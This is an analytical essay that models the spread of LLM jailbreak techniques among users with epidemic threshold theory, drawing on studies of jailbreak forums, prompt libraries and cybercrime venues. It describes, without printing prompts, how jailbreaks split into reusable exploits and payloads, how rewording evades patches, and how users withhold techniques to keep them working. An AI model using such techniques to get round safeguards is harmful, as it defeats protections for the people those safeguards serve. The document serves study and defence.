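# Epidemic Thresholds and the Spread of Jailbreak Techniques Among Users, With and Without Adaptive Avoidance

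## Jailbreak sharing described as an epidemic

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a large language model to do what its safeguards should stop. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to refuse requests for things like malware or help with fraud, and many add separate filters for the model's inputs and outputs. Users began looking for wordings that get past these safeguards as soon as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they have been sharing the ones that work ever since.

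Jailbreak techniques pass from user to user, and users give them up after a while, so their spread resembles that of an infection. Epidemiologists have a well-developed theory of when an infection that starts with a few people dies out and when it reaches a sizeable share of the population. They call the dividing line the epidemic threshold. In this theory, whether a jailbreak technique crosses the threshold depends on how readily users pass it on and how long they keep using it. It is harder to determine whether the threshold changes when people react to what they have heard by avoiding a technique, reporting it or keeping it to themselves.

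### What spreads, and where

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a malicious prompt into an exploit, the phrase that defeats the safeguards, and a payload, the harmful request. Some exploits work with any payload, while others work with only one. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation work with any payload, partly because people can reuse and share them. A jailbreak technique is this reusable way of wording requests. A prompt is one text that one user submits, and a variant is a reworded copy of a technique.

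The line between a variant and a new technique is partly a matter of judgment. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied Tensor Trust, an online game whose players guarded a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and broke into other accounts by submitting text. They found 271,378 distinct attack texts and sorted them by overlapping strings of characters into 121,226 families. A research assistant who did not know the study's questions judged that 98% of sampled pairs within a family used the same technique. The assistant also judged that 73% of 30 pairs from separate families, which a slightly looser rule would have joined, shared a technique. Tracking each text separately may therefore split a large outbreak into many small ones.

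Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered jailbreak prompts from Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, one of which drew on images posted to Twitter and Reddit. These sources differ in ways that affect how techniques spread. Anyone can read an open forum, while a Discord server requires an invitation link. On a prompt library such as FlowGPT or the defunct JailbreakChat, a user uploads a prompt once and strangers can find it weeks later. JailbreakChat also sorted its prompts by net votes, so visitors saw the popular ones first.

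Epidemic theory reduces this sharing to a contact network, in which two users are linked if one can pass a technique to the other. A user's degree is their number of links, and a hub is a user or account with far more links than most.

### Three standard models

The standard models sort people into classes and set the rates at which they move between them. Unaware users have not encountered the technique, while active users use and share it. The transmission rate, β, is the rate at which an active user passes the technique along one link to an unaware user who adopts it.

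In the susceptible-infected (SI) model, users who start sharing a technique never stop. Castaldo, Frasca and Venturini (2022), in *On Online Attention Dynamics*, write the model as a single equation, in which the active share of users grows at a rate equal to β times the active share times the unaware share. Growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as unaware people run out. However small β is, the technique eventually reaches everyone within reach, so the model has no epidemic threshold. It suits the first days of a new technique, before users tire of it.

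In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, people who recover can be infected again. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) gives influenza and computer viruses as examples where recovery brings no lasting protection. The jailbreak equivalent is a user who loses interest in a technique and returns to it when a friend posts it again. The removal rate, δ, is the rate at which active users stop using and sharing a technique for any reason. A technique can persist indefinitely in this model, with as many people taking it up as dropping it.

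In the susceptible-infected-removed (SIR) model, people who stop spreading something never start again. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of how researchers model the spread of opinions and information, defines the removed as those who no longer spread the rumour or disease. Every outbreak in this model ends, so the open question is how many people it reaches first.

In the SIS and SIR models, the outcome depends on how fast active users pass the technique on compared with how fast they stop using it. This comparison is usually summarized by the reproduction number R, the average number of new active users that one active user produces. R0 is the value of R when almost nobody has encountered the technique. If R0 is below 1, each generation of users is smaller than the last.

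Which model fits depends on why people stop. The SIS model fits users who got bored and may come back, but not those who have given up jailbreaks for good. Real communities surely contain both.

| Element | In a disease | In jailbreak sharing | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | A meeting that could pass on the germ | A post, message or library page through which one user can show another the technique | Fairly well, except that a library page reaches strangers |
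| Infection | The germ takes hold | An unaware user takes up the technique and becomes active | Weakly: the user chooses |
| Infectious period | The time during which a patient can infect others | The time during which a user uses and shares the technique, 1/δ on average | Partly: a post stays readable after its author has stopped |
| Recovery | The body clears the germ | The user stops using and sharing | Weakly: a patch can stop everyone at once |
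| Immunity | Protection after illness or vaccination | Lasting refusal to use the technique, or inability to | Weakly: a variant can undo it |
| Awareness | Knowing of an outbreak and taking care | Having heard of the technique and changed one's behaviour | Weakly: hearing of it can also be the first step to using it |

### Where the translation is weak

Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) point out in *The power of a good idea* that people usually spread ideas deliberately and usually benefit from acquiring them, so they seek out ideas but avoid diseases. The β of a jailbreak technique therefore depends on what the recipients want as well as on the technique. It also depends on what they have seen the technique do. Players in Tensor Trust, for example, mostly reused attacks that had worked.

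A second difficulty is that users choose whether to try a technique. The network scientists Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts observed that in the standard disease models, and in several early models of social spread, the chance of infection from each contact doesn't depend on earlier contacts. But a user may wait until three acquaintances have vouched for a technique, or may give up on it after one failure. If many users behave like that, a β estimated from first exposures will be wrong for later ones.

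Some users also take up a technique without contact with other users. Frank Bass's 1969 model of how new products sell, which Castaldo and colleagues review, has separate terms for people who adopt unprompted and people who imitate. In jailbreaking, the unprompted adopters are users who read about a technique in the news or work one out alone. Independent invention is common, at least in the game. The attacker was the first observed user of the text in 48% of the successful hijacks (attacks that made the model grant access directly) that Chen and colleagues classified.

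Users rewrite jailbreak techniques on purpose, often because a company has just blocked them, whereas germs mutate by accident. After an OpenAI update in November 2023, Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, and the success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857. A user who has "recovered" from one variant may therefore be fully susceptible to the next.

An epidemiologist would find patches the oddest feature of jailbreak sharing. A patch is a change by the model's provider that stops a technique from working for everyone. In the standard models, people recover one at a time, at rate δ, but a patch is more like a cure that reaches every patient at once, whether or not they have had contact with each other. An average removal rate hides this difference. Two techniques with the same average working life can have quite different histories, since one may fade as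 users drift away while the other stays popular until it is patched.

### Two opposite kinds of avoidance

An avoider is a user who has heard of a technique and declines to use or share it. Adaptive avoidance is broader and covers any change users make in using, sharing or reporting a technique because they have heard of it. It includes two kinds of behaviour with nearly opposite aims.

Users who reject the technique work against its spread. Ignoring it lowers β, dropping it after a try raises δ, and reporting it to the provider may lead to an earlier patch.

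Other users want to keep the technique from being patched, so they go on using it but stop posting it in public or mentioning it where the provider's staff might read it. Discord's invitation links and private channels suit this purpose, and Shen and colleagues thought some prompts' slow spread out of Discord might be intentional. Withholding lowers β because fewer people see the technique, and it probably lowers δ because the technique works for longer. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two, so withholding could either help or hinder the spread overall.

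An outside observer could easily mistake one behaviour for the other because public posts decline in both cases. A fall in forum activity is therefore poor evidence that users have turned away from a technique. Withholders also don't fit the standard classes, because they use the technique as active users do but share it with hardly anyone.

### Ideas as epidemics since 1964

Researchers began treating ideas as infections about sixty years ago. Goffman and Newill (1964), in *Generalization of Epidemic Theory*, applied the mathematics of disease to how ideas spread. Goffman and Newill (1967), in *Communication and Epidemic Processes*, extended the approach to any process in which information passes through a population, human or not.

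Daley and Kendall (1964), in *Epidemics and Rumours*, credited Goffman and Newill with the analogy but warned that even the qualitative results for rumours need not match those for epidemics. In their model, a person stops spreading a rumour on meeting someone who already knows it. Early on, almost nobody has heard the rumour, so spreaders rarely meet anyone who would make them stop, and the rumour takes off however low the transmission rate. The model therefore has no epidemic threshold. Whether jailbreak sharing has one depends partly on why users lose interest, and a plausible reason is that everyone has already seen the jailbreak.

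For decades few people fitted such models to data. Bettencourt and colleagues did so with Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to organise calculations about particles. They went through physics journals page by page and counted the authors who used the diagrams in the United States and Japan from 1949 to 1954 and in the Soviet Union from 1952 to 1959. They then tried several models, and plain SIR fit the data worst in all three countries. Adding a class of people still learning the method and a class of sceptics roughly halved the average error for the American data, from 2.8 authors per data point to 1.5.

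In this older work, the sceptics most resemble avoiders. Lev Landau, for example, blocked discussion of Feynman diagrams in his Moscow seminar. In the models, sceptics reduce the number of possible adopters, and a large enough share of them prevents an idea from spreading.

The models fit the data much more tightly than they determined R0. Under SIR, the best-fitting value for Japan was 49.6, while the average over many acceptable parameter sets was 16.9. Both values are far enough above 1 that the conclusion still holds. For a jailbreak technique near the threshold, this much uncertainty would leave it unclear whether the technique was spreading or dying out.

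A model can also fit past data well and still predict the future wrongly. Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, treated joining a social network as infection and leaving it as a recovery that also spreads by contact. They validated the model on web searches for MySpace, then applied it to Facebook and predicted a rapid decline within a few years, but Facebook kept growing.

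### No direct study so far

Literature searches up to early December 2026 found no published study that fits a threshold model to the spread of jailbreaks among human users. Research on malware is further along. *Bending the Curve* (2026), a paper on ransomware, describes a growing body of work that derives reproduction numbers for self-propagating malware and fits them to recorded traces. Unlike that malware, which copies itself, a jailbreak technique spreads only if people want it.

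The closest match is a study of AI agents, *Behind the Prompt* (2026). Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues collected 370,737 posts from the first twelve days of Moltbook, a social network where every account belongs to an AI agent configured by a person. They used an SIS model to track how mentions of various capabilities spread between communities. One was prompt injection, which is closely related to jailbreaking and uses text to make a model set aside its instructions. They estimated the R0 for these mentions at 1.09, which they took to mean that new communities picked up the subject faster than old ones dropped it.

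That number cannot show that prompt injection is above the epidemic threshold, because the method could never place a technique below it. Zerhoudi and colleagues computed R0 as 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents who had mentioned the capability by the end of the period, among the 18,350 who had mentioned any capability. For prompt injection, 1,586 agents had, so f is about 0.086 and R0 is about 1.09 (an illustrative recalculation). As they acknowledge, the result exceeds 1 whenever anyone has mentioned the subject. In an SIS model, moreover, the formula holds only if f is the share active at one time once the spread has settled, not the share who have ever been active. They also shuffled the dates of the posts and found that mentions of the group of risky capabilities that includes prompt injection did not follow one another more closely than chance would produce.

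Studies of people examine behaviour closer to jailbreak sharing among users, but make less use of epidemic models. Chen and colleagues could see which player had received which attack from whom, and traced texts through as many as seven successive targets. However, they fitted no threshold model, and attacking was a permitted move in a game. Piet and colleagues describe a diffusion process in which users discover a jailbreak and then adopt it at scale. But their dataset sampled JailbreakChat prompts for each day in proportion to net votes, so the rise and fall of those prompts in the data reflects votes rather than observed sharing between users.

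A direct study is feasible in principle. Lee, Garbett and Wilkinson (2018), in *A Network Epidemic Model for Online Community Commissioning Data*, fitted an SI model to campaigns that people had shared over social networks to propose new mobile apps. They knew when each person had joined and, for at least one campaign, who had passed it to whom. They could not observe the full network of acquaintances, so they estimated it together with the transmission rate. In tests on simulated data, some of the model's parameters were hard to estimate separately. A jailbreak study would need to record when each user adopted a technique and from whom, as well as when they stopped using it, because a model without a removal rate has no epidemic threshold.

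## Where the epidemic threshold comes from

An epidemic threshold exists only where users eventually stop sharing. In the SI model they never stop, so a lower β only delays a technique's spread. The speed of spread also depends on the network, which can be written as a link matrix. For N users, this is an N-by-N table with a 1 where two users are linked and a 0 where they are not. We can give each user a number, then replace it with the sum of their contacts' numbers. For some choices of starting numbers, this multiplies every number by the same factor. The largest such factor is λ1, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix.

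For example, if every user has 4 links and is assigned the number 1, the numbers of each user's contacts add up to 4, so λ1 is 4. In a star, one hub links to 100 users, called leaves, who have no other contacts. If the hub is assigned 10 and each leaf 1, the hub's contacts add up to 100 and each leaf's only contact has 10. Each total is 10 times the user's own number, so λ1 is 10.

The standard estimate of the early growth rate in the SI model is βλ1. For example, if β were 0.01 per day, the number of active users would double about every 17 days in the 4-link network and every 7 days in the star. This growth rate is somewhat too high when users have few links, because one of each new user's links leads back to the user who passed on the technique.

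### When users can return to a technique

The SIS model adds removal at rate δ and lets people who have stopped start again. Sahneh and Scoglio (2011), in *Epidemic Spread in Human Networks*, give the usual equation for each user. If pᵢ is the probability that user i is active, and aᵢⱼ is the entry in the link matrix for users i and j, then

dpᵢ/dt = β(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼpⱼ − δpᵢ

The first term is the rate at which user i takes up the technique. It adds up the contributions of all contacts who might be active and multiplies the sum by 1 − pᵢ, the probability that user i is not already active. The second term is the rate at which user i stops using the technique.

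The equations for different users depend on one another and have no simple solution. But to find out whether a technique can gain a foothold, it is enough to look at the start, when every pᵢ is close to zero. The factor 1 − pᵢ is then close to 1, which leaves

dpᵢ/dt = β Σⱼ aᵢⱼpⱼ − δpᵢ

The sum over contacts is the same step that defines λ1. If the probabilities start in the pattern that this step multiplies by λ1, each of them grows at the rate βλ1 − δ. No other pattern grows faster. The technique therefore dies out if βλ1 is below δ and spreads if it is above, so the threshold is

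β/δ = 1/λ1

This gives a threshold of 0.25 for the 4-link network and 0.1 for the star. The star has the lower threshold, even though its users average fewer than two links each, because the hub and its leaves keep passing the technique back and forth.

Wang and colleagues obtained this result for arbitrary fixed networks in 2003, using a discrete-time model. Sahneh and Scoglio report that Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley proved it in 2005 without treating users as independent, and that Van Mieghem and colleagues derived the continuous-time equation above in 2009.

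### Why the true threshold can be higher

The equation is a mean-field approximation, so it treats users' states as independent of one another. A user who has just taken up a technique got it from a contact who is probably still active, so the technique can't spread further along the link between them. The equation counts that link as if the technique could.

*Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (Van Mieghem, 2014) gives the equation without this approximation. For each link, the exact equation includes the probability that one user is active and the other is not, which equals the probability that the first is active minus the probability that both are. The simplified equation drops the second part, so it can only overstate the spread. If a technique dies out in the simplified equation, it also dies out in the exact model. Therefore, 1/λ1 is a lower bound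 on the true threshold. A technique cannot persist for long below this bound, and it may still die out slightly above it.

The true threshold is higher than the bound by an amount that depends on the network. Van Mieghem notes that the bound is very close when every user is linked to every other and less accurate for a star. *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models* (Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi, 2016) tightened it by tracking pairs of users. A related correction in *Robustness and fragility of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic models on complex networks* (2018) puts the threshold at ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), where k is a user's degree and the brackets mean an average over all users. For the 4-link network, this raises the estimate from 0.25 to 0.33 (an illustrative calculation). Using large simulations, *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible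 model on networks* (Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2012) found that 1/λ1 usually scaled correctly with network size but was often off by a constant factor.

The same lower bound holds for the SIR model. Users who have stopped for good cannot spread the technique again, so the SIR threshold is never below the SIS threshold on the same network.

### When users stop for good

The SIR threshold is easier to find by following the technique from user to user. An active user with an unaware contact will either pass the technique on, at rate β, or stop first, at rate δ. The probability of passing it on is the transmissibility:

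T = β/(β + δ)

Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, defined T more generally, as an average over links with different transmission rates and people with different infectious periods. He then imagined marking each link along which the disease would pass. An outbreak reaches exactly the people connected to the first case by marked links. This turns the epidemic into a problem in percolation theory, the study of when randomly chosen links join into a cluster that spans a large part of a network.

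Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, give a short derivation of the threshold. Suppose that users are linked at random and that a technique has just arrived along a link. The user at the end of that link is not typical, because someone with 80 links is twenty times as likely to be there as someone with 4. The chance of arriving at a user with k links is therefore proportional to k times the share of such users. One of the k links is already used up, which leaves k − 1 for passing the technique on. Averaged over everyone the technique might reach, the number of onward links is

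(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩

Each onward link transmits with probability T, so R0 is T times this number. Setting R0 to 1 gives the threshold:

T = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

An invented community of 1,000 users illustrates the formula. Its links are random, and 950 users have 4 links each while 50 hubs have 80 each. The average degree is 7.8 and the average squared degree is 335.2, so the threshold is 7.8/327.4, or about 2.4%. Hubs make up 5% of the users, but about 51% of links followed at random lead to one, and each hub has 79 further links.

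If the same number of links were spread evenly, with 800 users having 8 links and 200 having 7, the threshold would be about 15%. A technique would have to be roughly six times as transmissible to spread in this community as in the uneven one.

The 2.4% threshold is slightly too low for a community this small. With only 50 hubs, random pairing would often link the same two hubs twice, and a second link adds no new contact. Allowing at most one link per pair raises the threshold to about 3%. *Cut-offs and finite size effects in scale-free networks* finds more generally that a limited number of users restricts how large hubs can be and creates correlations between the degrees of linked users.

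Newman checked the percolation result with simulations on networks of 100,000 people. For one set of unequal degrees, the theory predicted a threshold of 0.329 and the simulations gave 0.32. A model with no network structure, in which everyone mixes freely, predicted 0.558 for the same average number of transmissions per person.

The first user usually has fewer links than the users the technique reaches later. At a T of 5% in the example community, a randomly chosen first user passes the technique to 0.39 others on average, while each later user passes it to about 2.1. Someone who counted only the first user's recipients would wrongly conclude that the technique was dying out.

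The formula gives a value of T, although some works state it for β/δ, including the review *Toward epidemic thresholds on temporal networks* (Leitch, Alexander and Sengupta, 2019). The difference is negligible in the example community, where a T of 2.4% corresponds to a β/δ of 0.024. In the even community, the threshold is 0.15 for T but 0.17 for β/δ.

The formula also assumes that every link is equally likely to transmit. This may well be wrong for hubs, who cannot talk at length to all their contacts. Newman considered the case in which the chance of transmission along each of a person's links is inversely proportional to their number of links. Someone with twenty times the contacts then infects no more people than anyone else, and an epidemic is impossible whatever the distribution of degrees. Yang, Tang and Gross (2015), in *Large epidemic thresholds emerge in heterogeneous networks of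 heterogeneous nodes*, similarly found that unequal degrees can raise the threshold if the best-connected people are also the hardest to infect.

### Networks with very unequal degrees

The example community has a low threshold because ⟨k²⟩, the average squared degree, is large. In some networks, ⟨k²⟩ increases without limit as the network grows. The usual example is a power-law network, in which the share of users with k links is proportional to k raised to a negative power. With an exponent of 3, users with 20 links are eight times as common as users with 40. The average degree stays finite, but a few hubs with very many links drive up ⟨k²⟩.

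*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) starts from reports on 814 computer viruses between 1996 and 2000. Many of these viruses survived for months while infecting only a tiny fraction of computers. Standard models could explain this only if every such virus lay just above the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated the SIS model on power-law networks with an exponent of 3 and up to 8.5 million nodes, and found no threshold. Their mean-field formula for the threshold is ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, which falls to zero as ⟨k²⟩ grows.

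Even with a vanishing threshold, an infection may not spread widely. In their model, the share of infected nodes becomes exponentially small when β/δ is low. As an illustration, their approximate formula gives about 7% of nodes infected at any time when β/δ is 0.1, but only about 0.25% when it is 0.05. A jailbreak technique in such a network could persist for a very long time with hardly anyone using it.

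The mean-field formula also implies that the threshold stays above zero when the exponent is greater than 3, because ⟨k²⟩ is then finite. Chatterjee and Durrett proved that this is wrong for the SIS model, where the threshold falls to zero as the network grows for every exponent above 3. They assumed that everyone had at least 3 links and was infected at the start, and they showed that a fixed share of people then remains infected for a time that grows almost exponentially with the size of the network. This shows that an established infection persists, not that a single first case is likely to start one.

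Their proof relies on hubs. A large hub and its contacts can keep reinfecting one another for a long time, as in the star. When the infection dies out around one hub, it can return from another, because even distant hubs are only a few steps apart.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, explained the same effect physically. In the SIS model, the largest hub and its contacts sustain the infection whenever β/δ exceeds 1 divided by the square root of the hub's degree. In an illustrative calculation using their equations for a star with 100 leaves, the hub is infected about 71% of the time and each leaf about 12.5% when β/δ is 0.2, but neither stays infected when β/δ is 0.1 or below.

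They also showed that the SIR model behaves differently. They simulated it on power-law networks with an exponent of 4.5. For these networks, the formula based on average degrees gives a threshold of about 0.31, while the formula based on the largest hub gives between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on network size. The simulated thresholds were much closer to 0.31, because a hub in the SIR model can be active only once and so cannot be a lasting source of infection.

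Other physicists objected that activity around a hub might not spread further. In an illustrative network of a million users, where one account has 2,500 contacts and everyone else has 4 links, that account could keep a technique going among its contacts at a β/δ just above 0.02, but almost everyone else would never encounter it. On this view, the threshold for reaching a sizeable share of a network could be well above the threshold for survival around its largest hub.

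Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013), in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, replied that hubs can reinfect one another through chains of ordinary people, without direct links. They concluded that the SIS threshold vanishes in random networks with short paths whenever the number of high-degree people falls off more slowly than exponentially. Bhamidi, Nam and colleagues (2019), in *Survival and extinction of epidemics on random graphs with general degrees*, later proved that infections with a low enough rate die out quickly in random networks if very high degrees are exponentially rare. When high degrees are more common than that, an infection that starts with everyone infected persists for a very long time at any fixed rate above zero.

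For jailbreak techniques, the difference between the two models depends on whether prominent users return to techniques they have dropped, and whether their contacts can prompt them to do so. An account that posts to followers but never reads their posts has only outgoing links, and a star made of such links has a λ1 of zero. The followers cannot revive the account's interest in a technique, even though the account can inform a great many people at once.

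### What changes in a finite community

Real communities are finite, and Van Mieghem points out that every finite network has a threshold above zero. That threshold can still be very low. According to *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, some power-law networks of about 10,000 nodes have a threshold almost ten times lower than networks whose nodes all have similar numbers of connections, with the same average degree.

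The SIS threshold also needs a different definition in a finite network, because every technique eventually disappears, even far above the threshold. At some point, by chance, no active users remain to restart the spread. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras define the threshold by how long this takes. Below it, the expected survival time grows only logarithmically with the number of users. Above it, survival time grows exponentially with some power of that number, and in a large community this can be longer than anyone would ever observe.

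The size of the largest hub can vary greatly between otherwise similar networks. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found that this variation does not average out in large power-law networks with exponents above 3, so an average over many of them can mix some networks above their thresholds with others below. Two forums with the same number of members and the same average activity may have quite different thresholds because one has a single very well-connected member.

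In the example community, however, the largest hub makes little difference by itself. A lone hub with 80 links would sustain a technique only at a β/δ above 0.11. But the 50 hubs have many links to one another, and the mean-field formula gives an SIS threshold of 0.023. The SIR threshold is nearly the same, at 0.024, so the choice of model hardly affects the threshold in this community.

The derivations so far also assume that links never change, but forum members join and leave. Leitch and colleagues describe a model by Volz and Meyers in which people continually exchange their contacts for new ones while the number of contacts stays the same. Faster exchange lowers the SIR threshold because an infected person meets new people instead of those already infected. In the even community, very fast exchange would lower the threshold for β/δ from 0.17 to 0.13. In the example community, the threshold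 would fall by only about 5% because hubs already supply plenty of new contacts. Both calculations are illustrative.

Links that change quickly can instead keep the SIS threshold above zero. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras note that the threshold vanishes at exponents above 3 only when links are fixed, because a hub and its contacts can then keep reinfecting one another. They add that real diseases usually spread through contacts that change over short periods.

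### Chance, reach and harm above the threshold

A technique above the threshold can spread widely, but the threshold does not show how many users it will reach. Newman's equations give the final reach in the SIR model. The table applies them to the example community and to the even one. The figures are illustrative and assume both communities are very large.

| Transmissibility (T) | Reach in the example community | Reach with the same links spread evenly |
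|---|---|---|
| 2% | Dies out | Dies out |
| 5% | 13% | Dies out |
| 10% | 25% | Dies out |
| 20% | 47% | 59% |
| 30% | 67% | 91% |

Hubs let a technique spread at values of T that would be far too low in the even community, but a lower threshold does not imply a larger outbreak. At a T of 5%, a technique that takes off in the community with hubs reaches about 85% of the hubs but only 9% of the other users. At a T of 30%, it reaches a smaller share of this community than of the even one, because most users in the community with hubs have only 4 links and many never receive the technique through any of them.

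Many techniques above the threshold also fail by chance, since the first user may stop before passing anything on. In Newman's analysis, the probability that a randomly chosen first case starts an epidemic equals the share of people the epidemic finally reaches, which would be 13% at a T of 5%. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, showed that the two are equal only if everyone stays infectious for the same length of time. Otherwise, someone who recovers early is unlikely to infect anyone, while someone who stays infectious longer may infect several people. This variation leaves the threshold and the final reach unchanged but lowers the chance that an outbreak takes off.

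In the example community, if users stop at a constant rate δ, the chance that a technique introduced by one random user takes hold falls from 13% to about 8%. The chance is about 6% when the first user has 4 links and 56% when the first user is a hub. Even at twice the threshold, then, more than nine in ten techniques introduced by one random user would fade away, so seeing a technique fail once does not show that it was below the threshold.

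Repeated introductions make a large outbreak much more likely. If ten random users independently introduced the same technique to the community, the chance that at least one started a large outbreak would be about 58% (again illustrative). This could matter for jailbreaks because Tensor Trust players often seem to have found their attacks themselves. In *Die-out Probability in SIS Epidemic Processes on Networks*, Liu and Van Mieghem (2016) likewise estimate the chance of early failure in the SIS model from the number of people first infected, β/δ and λ1.

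The amount of harm depends on facts that none of these equations include. In them, a user who tries a technique once out of curiosity counts the same as one who uses it to prepare a crime. A technique that spreads to thousands of people may produce little more than rude jokes, while one that is well below the threshold and never leaves a small group could help a member do serious damage.

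## Forums, prompt libraries and prominent accounts

The example community is defined as having 50 hubs. Nobody has published a map of who can show a jailbreak to whom in a real community, so researchers have to infer the hubs from who posts, how often and where.

The fullest count of posters comes from Shen and colleagues and is now three years old. They extracted 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, nine of them on Reddit or Discord, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mainly because users had tagged them that way or posted them somewhere devoted to jailbreaking. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts.

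### Who posts and who gets read

Most of those accounts (632, or 78.7%) shared a jailbreak prompt only once. Twenty-eight accounts shared prompts over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active was a Discord account that refined and posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days. If none of their prompts overlapped, the 28 accounts made up 3.5% of the sharers and supplied about 18% of the collection (an illustrative calculation).

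A user's reach depends on the size of the forum as well as how often they post, so frequent posters are not necessarily the network's hubs. The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members at the time, and Shen and colleagues extracted jailbreak prompts from only 183 accounts there. Most members presumably read without posting. Someone who posted there once could reach thousands of people, as a hub would, while the post stayed near the top. A daily poster on a small Discord server might reach a few dozen.

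The general ChatGPT forum on Reddit has few heavy posters too. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted 89,346 people who had posted there, with a median of one post each. Only 32 had posted more than 50 times, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters.

Attention may be much less evenly spread than posting. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined a related kind of forum, where people make and request synthetic intimate images of others without their consent. The ten most active named accounts wrote 61 of the 100 posts that drew the most engagement. If jailbreak forums work similarly, the hubs are the accounts that others read and respond to, and a count of posts would miss some of them. Shen and colleagues recorded who posted a prompt but not who read it, so their data can't be used to calculate the average squared degree that the threshold formula needs.

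### How the venues have changed

In 2023, jailbreak prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first. The earliest large group of similar prompts appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Prompts reached websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord.

That order changed during the year. Until August, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts, but from September onwards more than 75% came from websites, especially FlowGPT. Two of the large groups appeared only there. Shen and colleagues thought that users had begun to offer prompts packaged with a model as a service on websites, and were increasingly using the forums to advertise these services.

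More recent data cannot show whether that shift lasted. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 distinct techniques between January and May 2025. Of these, 42.9% came from Discord, 31.3% from Reddit, 18.2% from the code-hosting site GitHub and 7.6% from security forums. The study didn't monitor prompt libraries such as FlowGPT, so Discord's share could reflect either a return from websites or a difference in coverage. It also took only a single snapshot, and its diagram of a technique moving between platforms is hypothetical.

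Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, sampled 97,895 AI-related threads on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025, then extended the sample to July 2026. Members were still requesting and sharing jailbreaks at the end of that period. But since late 2024 they had complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many turned to jailbreaks for open models that they could run on their own computers, where a provider could not patch the model.

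If a technique works for a week, users have little time to share it. To stay at the 2.4% threshold in the example community, a hub would have to pass the technique to about two of its 80 contacts in that week, and about one in fourteen ordinary users would have to pass it to one contact (illustrative figures). This seems easy for a hub that posts to all its contacts at once, but it would be hard if each contact needed persuading.

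### Why a few families grew large

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreak prompts by how much editing it would take to turn one into another, and found 131 families. About 91% contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

The sorting explains part of that contrast, since a family with more prompts has more chances to involve another account or another month. But an epidemic model also predicts the skew. Near the threshold, most techniques fade after one or two users, and occasionally one spreads much further.

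The resemblance can be close even when no technique is above the threshold. Suppose that all techniques are equally good and that each active user produces an average of 0.75 new users (R = 0.75), with the variation that arises when users stop at a constant rate. In an illustrative calculation, 90% of techniques would then reach eight users or fewer, including the first, with an average of 1.9. The other 10% would average 23 users. These averages are close to the two accounts and 24 accounts in the real families, even though every technique in the calculation eventually dies out because R is below 1.

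The comparison is loose, because Shen and colleagues grouped prompts rather than accounts into families and observed only people who posted. Prompts that resembled no others may not have counted as families. Even a perfect match would not establish what caused the skew. Shen and colleagues suggest that users take effective prompts to other platforms and rewrite them. If so, the large families are the better techniques, and a mixture of many poor techniques and a few good ones could produce the same skew.

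Family size is therefore consistent with a threshold, but it doesn't prove that one exists or show which techniques are above it. A better test would compare how widely techniques of known effectiveness spread. Quality alone might explain a gradual rise in spread with effectiveness, but if spread stayed small up to some level of effectiveness and then rose steeply, that would be better evidence for a threshold, provided the techniques had started in similar places.

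### Libraries as outside sources

The discussion so far applies to users who need an active contact to take up a technique. A public library removes that requirement, because a prompt stays available there even after its author and the author's contacts have lost interest. Piet and colleagues report that JailbreakChat accepted prompts from anyone after brief vetting. Shen and colleagues found that the site stopped updating after May 2023, but Piet and colleagues say it operated into 2024.

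A library can be added to the SIS model as an outside source. Let i be the share of users who are active, and suppose that everyone has k links. Let ε be the rate at which a user who isn't active takes up the technique from the library. Then

di/dt = ε(1 − i) + βk·i(1 − i) − δi

The middle and last terms are the usual ones for sharing and stopping. The first is new and doesn't depend on how many users are already active. When nobody uses the technique, i is zero and the equation reduces to di/dt = ε, which is above zero. Use therefore starts again, so the technique can't stay extinct in this model.

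Below the threshold, βk is smaller than δ and few users are active. The factors 1 − i are then close to 1, and use settles where ε + βk·i equals δi, which gives

i ≈ ε/(δ − βk)

Without sharing, the library would maintain a level of about ε/δ. Sharing multiplies this by 1/(1 − R0), where R0 is βk/δ. At an R0 of 0.8, the library's direct recruits and everyone who learned from them total up to five times the number of users the library would maintain alone.

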